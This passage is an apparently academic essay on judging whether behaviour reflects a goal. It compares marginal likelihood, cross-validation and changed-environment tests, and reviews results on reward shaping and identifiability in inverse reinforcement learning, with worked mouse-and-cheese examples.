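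The differences in score on individual observations also show where a model goes wrong. Vehtari and colleagues compared two models of answers to a survey in Bangladesh, which asked people with arsenic in their wells whether they were interested in using a neighbor's well. Both models predicted the answer from the arsenic level and the distance to the nearest safe well, but one used the logarithm of the arsenic level. The logarithmic model scored 16.4 nats better, with a standard error of 4.4. The difference came from 10 to 15 people whose wells had high arsenic levels but who did not want to switch.

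The standard error is only approximate, because the leave-one-out forecasts share almost all their data and so are not independent. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that the standard error is unreliable when the models make similar predictions, when outliers make the models fit badly, or when there are few observations. Vehtari's rule of thumb is to treat any difference below 4 nats as small. For larger differences, the standard error is fairly trustworthy if there are more than 100 observations and the models are not badly wrong.

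Leave-one-out scores can also mislead when an observer compares many models. Suppose a mouse chooses at random and an observer tries 1,000 unrelated reward functions, each of which predicts a side for every choice. The luckiest one will typically match about 66 of the 100 choices, and its leave-one-out score will be about 4 nats better than a fair coin's. The score is inflated because the observer used all 100 choices to pick the reward function, even though each prediction was based on the other 99. For this reason, Vehtari and colleagues warn against using cross-validation to pick one model from a large number.

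### Scoring the prior or the posterior

Lotfi and colleagues object that the marginal likelihood scores a model's prior, whereas forecasts rely on its posterior. A model can have a poor prior and a very good posterior.

Suppose two observers model the softmax mouse. Before the first choice, one considers every β from 0 to 10 equally plausible, and the other every β from 0 to 1,000. After 100 choices they have practically the same posterior, concentrated around 0.69, because a mouse with a β above 10 would almost never miss the cheese, and this one missed it 20 times. They therefore make practically the same forecast of the next choice. But the log marginal likelihood is −53.5 for the first observer's model and −58.1 for the second's, which gives a Bayes factor of 100 in favor of the first.

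A model with a broad prior can even score lower on marginal likelihood than a narrower one that starts out better but never improves much. Lotfi and colleagues showed this with a curve made of waves at nine frequencies. They drew 100 noisy points from it and compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three. The larger model recovered the curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller one. (These scores can be positive because they are densities of continuous measurements, not probabilities.) After about 50 points, the larger model forecast the next point better than the smaller one did, but the marginal likelihood favored the smaller model until there were 297 points, because the larger model's bad early forecasts stayed in the total.

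Their partial remedy is the *conditional marginal likelihood*, which leaves out the early forecasts:

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, M) .$$

The observer chooses the cutoff *m*. With a cutoff of 85 and an average over 200 random orders of the data, this score clearly favored the nine-frequency model. It would also remove the difference between the two observers of the softmax mouse, provided the choices before the cutoff include a few misses. The score differs slightly from leave-one-out because the model keeps learning from each scored observation before it predicts the next.

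The same thing happened with 25 image-recognition networks. When the prior was tight, networks with a higher approximate marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. When Lotfi and colleagues loosened the prior, the correlation turned negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy under both priors. However, it does not protect against overfitting, because using it to choose a model fits that choice to the held-out data.

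### When none of the candidates is true

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) calls a comparison *M-closed* if one of the candidate models generated the data, and *M-open* if researchers know that none of them did and cannot write down the model that did. In an M-closed comparison, a model with a posterior probability of 0.99 has a 99% probability of being the true one. In an M-open comparison, no candidate is true, but the posterior still settles on the one closest to the truth as data accumulate. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) offers a Bayesian justification for using cross-validation to choose a predictive model when the comparison is not M-closed.

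Comparisons between goals and noise are nearly always M-open. Suppose the mouse got the cheese on its first 60 trips, then stopped being hungry, went left or right at random, and got it on 20 of the remaining 40. The total is again 80 out of 100, but neither "it wants the cheese, with reliability 0.8" nor "it chooses at random" is true of this mouse. The observer could add hunger to the goal model, but real mice also get distracted, explore and fall into habits, and nobody can list everything that makes an animal miss.

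Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens to posterior probabilities in such cases. They were interested in evolutionary trees, where Bayesian methods often report near-certainty. The first such analysis gave a probability of 0.9999 to one tree for five species of great apes. Their simplest example is a fair coin with two wrong models of it, which is easy to restate for the mouse. In the long run the mouse reaches the cheese half the time. One model has it seeking the cheese with reliability 0.6, and the other has it avoiding the cheese with reliability 0.6. The two are equally wrong. If the mouse reaches the cheese *x* times in *n* choices, the posterior odds for seeking are

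$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{2x-n} .$$

If the mouse goes to the cheese on 506 of 1,000 trips, the odds are 130 to one that it seeks the cheese. Both models' probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99 only when the total is from 495 to 505, which happens in 27% of data sets of this size. With a million choices, they stay in that range in 0.9% of data sets. In the rest, chance determines which model the observer is almost certain of.

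If one model is closer to the truth, more data eventually help, but it can take thousands of choices. Yang and Zhu changed the 0.4 to 0.42, which makes "avoids the cheese" the better model. In 14.8% of data sets of 1,000 choices, the worse model still got a probability above 0.99. The risk stayed above 1% up to 11,611 choices.

These models have no parameters to fit, so leave-one-out gives them the same scores as marginal likelihood, and the seeking model leads by 4.9 nats after 506 trips on either standard. Read as a Bayes factor, that lead amounts to odds of 130 to one, but as a difference in forecasting it has a standard error of 12.8 nats, which leaves the comparison undecided. In this case the standard error protects the observer from overconfidence, rather than the practice of holding data out.

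Defenders of the marginal likelihood can get similar protection by resampling the data. A comment on the blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) recommends BayesBag, a method by Huggins and Miller that averages the posteriors from many resampled versions of the data. For the mouse with 506 trips, BayesBag would lower the probability of "seeks the cheese" from 0.99 to about 0.65.

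In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) found overconfident probabilities in two prominent studies. In the first, the economists Smets and Wouters had compared nine versions of a model of the economy, and the marginal likelihoods gave one version a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples, one version had a probability above 0.99, but that version varied among five of the nine. The other study had concluded, with a probability of 1.00, that the sound of speech enters a network of three brain regions through one particular region. Some resamples of the 25 participants gave conclusive evidence for a different region.

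Oelrich and colleagues then showed that, for linear regression, the log Bayes factor varies most from sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are flexible but share little of that flexibility, and when they underestimate how variable the data are. Comparisons between goals and devices tend to meet all these conditions. A planner and a table of reactions have little in common, and both usually treat errors as independent even though an animal's performance varies from day to day.

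Vehtari advises researchers, where they can, to build a single rich model that includes all the uncertainties instead of choosing between models. For the mouse, such a model could estimate what fraction of its choices depend on the cheese, with the rest attributed to chance or habit. The observer would then learn how purposeful the mouse is, which is a better question to ask about a partly erratic animal than whether it has a goal.

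### What to hold out

In the example so far, the mouse makes one choice per trip. Most behavior consists of paths with many steps, and the result of cross-validation can depend completely on whether the observer holds out individual steps or whole paths.

Suppose each of the 100 trips is now ten steps long. The mouse picks a direction, walks to the end of the corridor without turning around, and finds the cheese there 80 times. The goal model forecasts each step from the position of the cheese alone. A *copying model* ignores the cheese and forecasts that each step will go the same way as the one before. It gives the first step of a trip a probability of one half in either direction. The observer scores both models by leave-one-out, first on the 1,000 steps and then on the 100 trips, where the task is to forecast which end the mouse will reach:

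| Held out | Goal model | Copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | −501 | −70 |
| Whole trips | −51 | −69 |

The copying model scores more than 400 nats higher on single steps, because the previous step correctly predicts nine steps out of ten, but it does no better than chance on whole trips. It correctly predicts that the mouse keeps going, but that doesn't help explain why the mouse set off to the left. Using the marginal likelihood would not have prevented the mistake, since the copying model also has the higher marginal likelihood on the 1,000 steps.

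This kind of leak has inflated results on real data. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) compared ordinary k-fold cross-validation with holding out whole people. The ordinary method made activity-recognition programs appear to perform about 10% better, and 16% better when the recordings were cut into overlapping windows. *Emotion-Recognition Using Smart Watch Sensor Data* (2018) describes an attempt to tell happy from sad people by how they walk. Accuracy fell when the researchers held out continuous stretches of walking instead of random windows, though for most participants it stayed above the baseline.

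Holding out whole paths is not enough if the model still sees each real step before it forecasts the next. This problem is known from *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to reproduce an expert's actions, such as a driver's. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that networks with access to the recent past predict the expert's actions better, even on held-out demonstrations, but do badly when put in control. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who appears in front of a car. The expert brakes at once, but the network has learned that drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing, so it brakes late or not at all. Such moments are rare, so they barely affect the average score. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes the same weakness in robot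 arms, where small errors compound because each action changes what the robot sees next. A fairer test is to give the model only the start of the path and have it forecast the rest from its own predictions.

Conversely, good forecasts from copying recent behavior don't show that there is no goal. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) found that assuming pedestrians keep their current speed and direction predicted their movement better than the best neural networks of the time. Pedestrians have destinations, but they mostly walk straight ahead on the way, so forecasts over a short distance reveal little about where they are going.

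What to hold out depends on the claim. If the claim is that this mouse wants the cheese, whole trips are a sensible unit. If the claim is that the mouse can find the cheese from anywhere, the observer should hold out all trips from some starting squares, because a goal model can work out a route from there, while a table of reactions may have no entries for what the mouse meets. If the claim is about mice in general, the observer should hold out whole mice. Vehtari considers holding out whole individuals the more interesting test in psychology, where predicting a new person's behavior usually matters more than predicting another trial by the same person. The result still applies only to the population the researchers sampled, which is often young university students.

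Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, give the formula for holding out groups. With *y<sub>j</sub>* as everything mouse *j* did and *D<sub>−j</sub>* as the data from all the other mice, it is

$$\text{elpd}_{\text{logo}} = \sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid D_{-j}) = \sum_j \big[\log p(D) - \log p(D_{-j})\big] .$$

The model is fitted without data from mouse *j*, so it can't use that mouse's own reliability and has to average over the range of reliabilities estimated from the other mice. Each term is therefore a difference between two log marginal likelihoods, as the right-hand side shows. Forecasting a new individual always requires averaging over a prior, but here most of the prior comes from data on other individuals.

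Some ways of splitting the data give very noisy scores, so matching the held-out unit to the claim isn't always best. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* that large-sample theory doesn't account for this noise. To choose between time-series models, Vehtari now recommends holding out blocks and scoring each block as a whole, which is usually more accurate than always forecasting the future from the past.

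Convenience or the available data may determine what counts as one observation, which Vehtari and colleagues call "an awkward feature" of predictive scores. The marginal likelihood has an advantage here because it is the probability of the whole record, so it doesn't depend on how the observer divides it.

### The reply from defenders of the marginal likelihood

Defenders of the marginal likelihood can accept most of this and reply that they want to know which hypothesis is true, not which fitted model forecasts best. Lotfi and colleagues grant this, and Vehtari makes a similar concession. If cross-validation prefers the simpler model, the extra effect may still exist but be too small to improve the forecasts. The 0.7 nats against the goal model for the mouse with 54 hits are therefore weak evidence about whether the mouse has a goal, whereas the Bayes factor of six to one in favor of the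 coin model at least addresses that question.

In the wave experiment, the nine-frequency model's prior treated all nine waves as about equally strong, but the higher frequencies were much weaker. That part of the hypothesis was false, and the marginal likelihood penalized it. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the model a prior that matched the true strengths, its fit hardly changed but its marginal likelihood rose. This is a good defense of the marginal likelihood if the strengths were part of the theory. But a researcher who only wanted to know how many frequencies there were would still have got the wrong answer from the marginal likelihood with 100 data points, even though one of the two candidates could reproduce the true curve exactly.

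The best example for defenders of the marginal likelihood may be Dennett's lectern, whose behavior is modeled with twenty equally plausible desires. After a minute, the observations have singled out the desire to stay put, and from then on the model forecasts perfectly. Its leave-one-out score is exactly the same as that of "lecterns don't move". Its marginal likelihood is still twenty times lower, because it includes the first minute, before the observations had singled out a desire. A forecaster can answer that the two models should tie, since they will make the same forecasts for as long as the lectern stays in the lecture room.

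## The case for testing in changed environments

Suppose someone carries the lectern out into the corridor. The model "the lectern wants to be in the lecture room" predicts that it will try to get back in, while "lecterns don't move" predicts that it will stay in the corridor. The two models predicted equally well in the lecture room, but a minute of watching the lectern in the corridor is enough to tell which predicts better there. In a *changed-environment test*, the observer fits each model in one environment and scores its predictions in another, without refitting. A goal, unlike a habit, implies new actions in new conditions, so defenders of this test think a goal model should have to predict those actions.

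### The generalization criterion

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, turned this demand into a formal procedure, developing a suggestion that Mosier had made in 1951. In their view, every model of behavior is wrong in its details, because theories leave gaps that researchers fill with convenient assumptions. Researchers mainly want to know which model rests on the right principle, and a good method should find that model among rivals that are too simple or too flexible. The procedure has six steps:

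1. Divide the conditions of the experiment into a calibration set and a generalization set. The calibration set must allow precise estimates of the parameters, and the generalization set must include conditions in which the models disagree.
2. Fit each model to the calibration data.
3. Check that the estimates are precise enough. If they aren't, go back to step 1.
4. Keep the fitted parameters, compute each model's predictions for the generalization set, and check that the predictions differ noticeably. If they don't, go back to step 1.
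5. Measure how far each model's predictions are from what happened in the generalization set.
6. Choose the model with the smallest error.

In ordinary cross-validation, the held-out data come from the same conditions as the rest. Busemeyer and Wang argue that it therefore adds little when samples are large. Let *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> be the results from two halves of the data, both collected under conditions *X*, and let μ be the results that an infinite sample would give. A model fitted to the first half has parameters θ̂<sub>1</sub>, which settle down to some value θ\* as the sample grows. With *Q* for the model's predictions and *D* for their distance from the results,

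$$D\big[Q(X,\hat\theta_1),\,S_1\big] \;\to\; D\big[Q(X,\theta^*),\,\mu\big] \;\leftarrow\; D\big[Q(X,\hat\theta_1),\,S_2\big].$$

As the sample grows, the errors on the fitted and held-out halves approach the same number. A flexible model that fits the first half of a huge sample better will therefore almost certainly predict the second half better too, whether or not it rests on the right principle. Busemeyer and Wang still recommend cross-validation for small samples and for predicting a repeat of the same experiment. They also suggest using it to choose models for the harder test in a changed environment.

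One of their demonstrations builds on an earlier study by Busemeyer and Townsend, in which students chose between two risky actions in 29 conditions with different payoffs and probabilities. Busemeyer and Wang fitted a model to the students' choices, treated it as the truth, and used it to simulate 2,000 choices per condition, 55 times. In this model, people compare the average value of the two actions, but less reliably when the payoffs vary more. They then fitted three wrong models to the 17 conditions with small to medium payoffs, and tested them on the 12 with large payoffs. The "principled" model allowed for the effect of variability but wrongly assumed that people value money in proportion to its amount. The other two ignored variability.

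The table gives each model's error relative to the true model. G² is twice the shortfall in log score, and AIC (the Akaike information criterion, which approximates cross-validation) adds 2 for each extra parameter. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Free parameters | AIC, familiar conditions | G², new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 840.8 | 6,420 |
| Complex | 6 | 44.8 | 74,216 |
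| Principled | 2 | 176.8 | 272 |

The complex model did best in the familiar conditions but by far the worst in the new ones, where it fell about 37,000 nats short of the true model, compared with 136 for the principled model. As payoffs grow, a model that ignores variability assigns increasingly extreme probabilities to choices, but the simulated choices do not become correspondingly consistent.

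The result is less surprising given that Busemeyer and Wang built the right principle into the simulation and tested the models in conditions where it mattered. A researcher with real data has to guess in which conditions the rival models will make different predictions.

### Moving the cheese

Suppose the cheese is on the right in every training trial, and the mouse goes right in 90 of 100 trials. The goal model and the habit "go right", each with reliability 0.9, then tie on every score because they make the same prediction in every trial.

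The experimenter then moves the cheese to the left for ten trials, and the mouse gets it in nine of them. The log scores are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{goal:}\quad & 9\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1 \approx -3.25\\ \text{chance:}\quad & 10 \ln 0.5 \approx -6.93\\ \text{habit:}\quad & \ln 0.9 + 9 \ln 0.1 \approx -20.83 \end{aligned}$$

The habit model does much worse than chance because nine of its confident predictions were wrong. The goal model leads it by 17.6 nats, so the ten trials in the new environment multiplied the odds of the goal over the habit by 43 million. The 100 trials in the old environment had left those odds unchanged.

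The marginal likelihood also separates the models once it includes the new trials, so this example does not favor held-out prediction over marginal likelihood. Suppose both models start with a uniform prior over reliability and are updated on the 100 training trials. Averaged over the resulting posteriors, their log scores on the new trials are −3.30 for the goal and −17.93 for the habit, which gives a Bayes factor of more than two million. The Bayes factor for all 110 trials is the same, since the models tied on the first 100. Choosing which behavior to collect is therefore a separate decision from choosing how to score it, and in this example it matters far more.

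However, both models must keep their reliability estimates from training. If the observer discards the training data and gives both models a fresh uniform prior, each has a log marginal likelihood of −4.70 on the ten new trials. They tie again because the prior allows a "go right" habit with a reliability of 0.1, which is really a habit of going left. Refitting the reliability in the new environment also produces a tie, so it isn't allowed in the test.

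The habit of always going right is also easy for the goal model to beat. A device model with separate entries for "smell on the left" and "smell on the right" would have learned nothing about the left during training. If the observer freezes the device model's predictions, they do no better than chance, and the goal model leads by 3.7 nats. If the observer lets both models learn during the test, the device model quickly fills in the missing entry, and the lead shrinks to 1.4 nats, or about four to one. The single rule "go toward the smell" still ties with the goal model, because the smell moved with the cheese.

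To test that rule, the experimenter has to change something else. A wire screen could block the direct route but let the smell through, leaving open a detour that starts in the opposite direction. A mouse that follows the smell will push at the screen, while a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the detour will first walk away from the screen. Dennett's test, in which the bar is moved an inch farther away, works the same way because the old movements no longer produce the old result. Each change tests only the rival explanations that predict different behavior under it. A device that had the right reaction listed for every possible environment would pass all of these tests.

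### Reward shaping

The observer in the corridor could list the rival explanations. In inverse reinforcement learning, the main rival to the correct reward function is often another reward function that fits just as well. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review a result from 1999 on how such rivals arise. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows:

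$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. The change, called *reward shaping*, leaves the best policy as it was. Along any path, the added terms cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0) .$$

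If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero in the long run. Every path from the same starting state then gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of the paths does not change. A mouse that gets a bonus for every step toward the cheese and loses it for every step away will behave like one that cares only about the cheese.

Fu and colleagues use a three-state example, retold here with a mouse, to show how such a reward can fail. The mouse stands in a middle room with two levers. Lever *a* opens room A and lever *b* opens room B, and after each visit the mouse returns to the middle room.

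| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Press lever *a* | 0 | +1 |
| Press lever *b* | 0 | −1 |
| Return from room A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from room B | −1 | 0 |

A round trip through A is worth +1 under both rewards, and a round trip through B is worth −1, so both rewards predict that the mouse will always press *a*. Then the experimenter swaps the wiring, so *a* leads to B. A mouse with the true reward will switch to *b*. The shaped reward still attaches its bonus to lever *a*, so it predicts that the mouse will press *a* forever and lose a point on every trip.

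Shaping does no harm if the bonus depends on where the mouse actually ends up. But if a method expresses the bonus as a reward for actions, the old wiring becomes part of the reward. The reward function then describes a habit instead of a goal, and no test in the old environment can reveal this.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic models. People's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model of the old rules can fail exactly when a government wants to use it. A reward that only reproduces the old behavior has the same weakness.

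Fu and colleagues proposed looking only for rewards that depend on the current state and not on the action. They proved that if the true reward has this form and every state in the environment is linked with every other, a state-only reward that explains the behavior differs from the true reward by at most a constant, so it carries over to every other environment. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

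A corridor fails this condition if the mouse has to move to a neighboring square at every step, because the odd-numbered squares are then linked only with each other, and so are the even-numbered ones. Adding a point to the reward on every odd square and subtracting one on every even square would not change the predictions (ignoring discounting), because the mouse has to alternate between them. But if the mouse is then allowed to stand still, an observer using the altered reward would predict that it lingers on odd squares.

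### Transfer to a new maze and a new body

Fu and colleagues tested the idea with a method they called *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL). One network learns to tell an expert's steps from an imitator's, while the imitator learns to fool it. The first network scores each step as

$$g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s) ,$$

so that *h* can absorb the shaping and leave *g* as an estimate of the reward. In a second version, *g* could depend on the action as well.

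The experimenters tried it on two tasks. In the first, a point moved through a small maze to a goal, and they moved the wall between training and testing, which blocked the old path. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forward, and they then shrank and disabled two of its legs. For each learned reward, they trained a new policy in the changed environment and measured how much true reward it earned. They also tested a policy that GAIL, an imitation method, had copied directly from the expert. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

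| Carried over to the new environment | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Reward that may depend on the action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward. The ant trained on the state-only reward scored less than half as much as with the true reward, but it did learn to turn around and crawl on its two good legs. With the reward that could depend on the action, the point went back to the blocked path and the ant didn't move forward at all.

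The state-only reward transferred best but scored lowest on a standard benchmark with an intact ant. It scored 1,089, compared with 1,239 for the action-dependent reward and 1,359 for the copied policy. An observer who judged the three by how well they reproduced familiar behavior would therefore have ranked it last.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the copied policy, which had to work in the new environment without retraining, while each reward was used to train a new policy. But the action-dependent reward had the same advantage and did no better than the copied policy. The experiments also measure how useful a reward is for training a new system, which differs somewhat from how well it explains the observed behavior. For example, a reward could produce a capable ant that moves quite differently from the expert.

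Later results were mixed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) cites three studies from 2020 to 2022 in which AIRL transferred poorly in some settings. Those studies attributed the failures to an overly idealized linking condition or to gaps in the proof that the method finds the right reward. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute them to excessive variation between runs of the reinforcement learning algorithms inside AIRL. They report much better transfer when they use one algorithm to recover the reward in the old environment and another, which makes better use of past experience, to learn from that reward in the new environment.

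### How many environments identify a reward

Restricting the reward to states is one way to remove the ambiguity, but some goals depend on actions, as when a mouse wants cheese but dislikes climbing. The alternative is to watch the same system in several environments, and there are precise theorems about this approach.

Cao and colleagues consider a system that follows the softmax rule and whose policy the observer knows exactly. In one environment with transition probabilities *T*, they prove that for every choice of a function *v* on the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π and has *v* as the value of being in each state:

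$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s) .$$

Here λ sets how random the choices are, like 1/β in the softmax rule. Since *v* can be anything, observing one environment leaves one number per state undetermined. A count gives the same result: with *n* states and *k* actions, the reward has *nk* numbers, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1), which is *n* fewer, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. So the observer can't tell whether the mouse likes a square for itself or for where it leads.

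The theorem also implies that some reward fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so a single environment can never refute the claim that the system has some reward. Adding a second environment makes the claim testable. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough in their transitions or discount factors, at most one reward explains both policies, up to an added constant. In a grid with 100 squares and four actions, two policies contain 600 independent numbers and a reward has only 399 adjustable ones, excluding the constant, which leaves 201 predictions that can turn out wrong.

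Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an easy way to check whether two environments differ enough. The observer stacks the transition probabilities of both environments into one large matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if that matrix has rank 2*n* − 1. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, it was enough to identify the reward to watch one expert whose moves went astray 20% of the time and another whose moves went astray 40% of the time. It was also enough to watch two experts who faced the same risk but discounted the future differently.

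These results assume that the observer knows the policies and transition probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. This is likely when the two environments are nearly the same, so a pair that suffices in theory may be of little use with 100 observed choices from each.

#### When the observer designs the environments

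Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, earlier asked what an experimenter could learn by choosing the environments. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes the units but not the behavior of a perfectly optimal agent. No experiment can remove this *representational* ambiguity, and there is little reason to want to. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when the environments tested so far did not distinguish between two different goals, and better experiments can remove it.

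Their example is an agent, such as a mouse in a maze, that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like a square *y* a little, enough to pass through it when that doesn't make the path to *x* longer. A maze with *x* walled off would show which is true. Another maze, in which *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, shows how much the agent likes *y* compared with *x*.

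An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few of them to learn how an agent values each state. Amin and Singh first run a knockout tournament, in which the agent can either stay in one state or switch to another. Many such pairs fit into one environment, so a single environment can halve the number of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds of the gamble until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state lies between the two extremes. For *d* states and a precision of ε, the number of environments grows only as log(*d*/ε). With 100 states and a precision of 1%, the experimenter needs about 20 environments.

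Real experimenters can't change the world this freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The experimenter picked each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27. With random mazes it was 0.97 at best, and the best method that used only one maze had an error above 5.

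#### When more environments do not help

Sometimes no number of environments is enough to determine the full reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, one that develops independently of everything else, including the system's actions. For example, a mouse can't change the weather, so we can't learn from its choices whether it prefers rain. An experimenter with the unlimited powers that Amin and Singh imagine could give the mouse a lever that makes it rain, but then the weather would no longer be exogenous.

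Zhang and colleagues claim that, for state-only rewards, one environment suffices if the matrix of transition probabilities under the best policy, minus the identity matrix, has rank *n* − 1. A world of squares and changing weather can meet this condition. Yet a mouse that likes rain and a mouse that doesn't will behave identically in it, so the condition can't be sufficient in general.

An observer who only wants to predict behavior may not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the old environments leads to the best policy in a particular new one exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a simulated grid with wind, four experts under different wind conditions were enough to predict the best policy under any other distribution of winds, although the reward remained ambiguous. More generally,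 Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare sources of data by the ambiguity they leave even with infinite data, and ask whether that ambiguity matters for the reward's intended use.

If the old data already determine what the goal model predicts in a changed environment, a wrong prediction counts against the combination of any fixed reward with the assumed theory of mistakes. If the old data leave the prediction open, the observer may only have picked the wrong reward from among those that fit. The first kind of environment is therefore better for testing whether the system has a goal at all, and the second is better for learning which goal it has.

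These theorems all assume that the system pursues its reward competently, with mistakes of a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows for a system that hates cheese but acts against its own goal, and that system would still look like a cheese lover in every maze.

### Lack of skill and changed beliefs

That assumption of competence is the weak point of the test when a prediction fails. A mouse that wants the cheese may miss it in a new environment because it can't swim, hasn't learned the route or is frightened by the new smell of the room. Suppose it gets the cheese in only six of the ten new trials. With its reliability still at 0.9, the goal model scores −9.84, which is better than the habit model's −14.24 but worse than chance at −6.93, even though the mouse got the cheese in most of the trials.

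The observer could allow a lower reliability in the new room. Busemeyer and Wang normally require *parameter invariance*, meaning that the fitted values stay the same in the new conditions, but they accept a weaker test in which every model gets the same number of new parameters. With a reliability of 0.6, the goal model's score improves to −6.73. The habit's score improves to −6.93 if its reliability can't go below one half. The goal model's lead over the habit falls from 4.4 nats to 0.2, which removes almost all the evidence in its favor.

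A better solution is to measure skill separately. The experimenter could leave the cheese on the right in half of the trials in the new room. The goal and the habit predict the same choice in those trials, so the results measure the mouse's reliability without favoring either model. The experimenter can apply that estimate to the trials with the cheese on the left. The experimenter can also give the mouse time to practice, much as Fu and colleagues trained a new policy for the damaged ant. The disputed results with AIRL show that the amount and kind of practice can determine whether a reward seems to transfer.

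Changed beliefs cause a similar problem. Suppose the mouse can't see or smell the cheese from the middle of the corridor. When the cheese moves, a mouse that wants it will still go right at first, because that is where the cheese has always been. We can't distinguish this mouse from one with a habit on the first trial, but we can on later trials. Say it goes right twice, finds nothing, and goes left in the other eight trials. A goal model in which the mouse changes its belief after one empty visit scores −3.25. One in which it knew the new location from the start scores −5.45, and the habit model scores −18.63.

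The observer has to decide before the test how to assign beliefs to the mouse. If the observer can choose any belief afterwards, every wrong turn can be explained ("it must have thought the cheese was there"), and the goal model can no longer fail. Dennett's lectern example had this problem. The easiest precaution is to let the mouse see where the cheese is before each trial.

Even with these precautions, success is more informative than failure. Habits and reflexes rarely produce the right new behavior by accident, so success in a well-chosen environment is strong evidence for a goal. Failure can have many causes, and I expect much of the disagreement about any particular failure to be about the agent's skill.

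### Who chooses the new environment

The tester also decides how different the new environment is. The goal model and the habit model both pass if the cheese moves by an inch, and both may fail if the corridor floods. Busemeyer and Wang acknowledge that their procedure works only if the researcher chooses both sets of conditions well. They consider splitting the conditions at random repeatedly, but expect a clever researcher's choice to be more revealing.

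Researchers can abuse the freedom to choose test environments. One who tries twenty new environments and reports only the three in which the goal model predicted behavior best makes the same mistake as one who picks whichever of 1,000 reward functions happens to fit best. Naming the environments in advance and reporting all the results prevents this.

A researcher can also follow a rule of picking the environment in which the fitted models disagree most. If either the goal model or the habit model is right, each trial with the moved cheese increases its lead over the other by 1.76 nats on average. A trial with the cheese on the right favors neither model. Amin and Singh use a similar rule to pick mazes, but theirs is for choosing between goals rather than between a goal and a habit.

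No rule determines how far the result extends. Using the marginal likelihood requires choosing a prior, and using this test requires choosing environments. A critic can object to either choice, but with this test the critic can also propose another environment and run the test again. An observer who claims only that the mouse wants the cheese in this corridor can reasonably stop after moving the cheese and putting up the screen, but one who claims that the mouse would go after cheese anywhere has to keep testing it in new mazes that doubters propose.

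## When the two scores disagree on the same data

An observer who can't move the cheese has to judge from the existing record. On some records, the marginal likelihood favors chance while leave-one-out cross-validation favors the goal. Both scores add up the models' log probabilities for the same choices, but they differ in how much of the data each prediction is based on.

### Counting the same predictions differently

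The marginal likelihood is a product of one-step-ahead predictions, so its logarithm is the sum of their log scores. The first prediction uses only the prior, and only the last uses all the other observations, as every prediction in leave-one-out cross-validation does.

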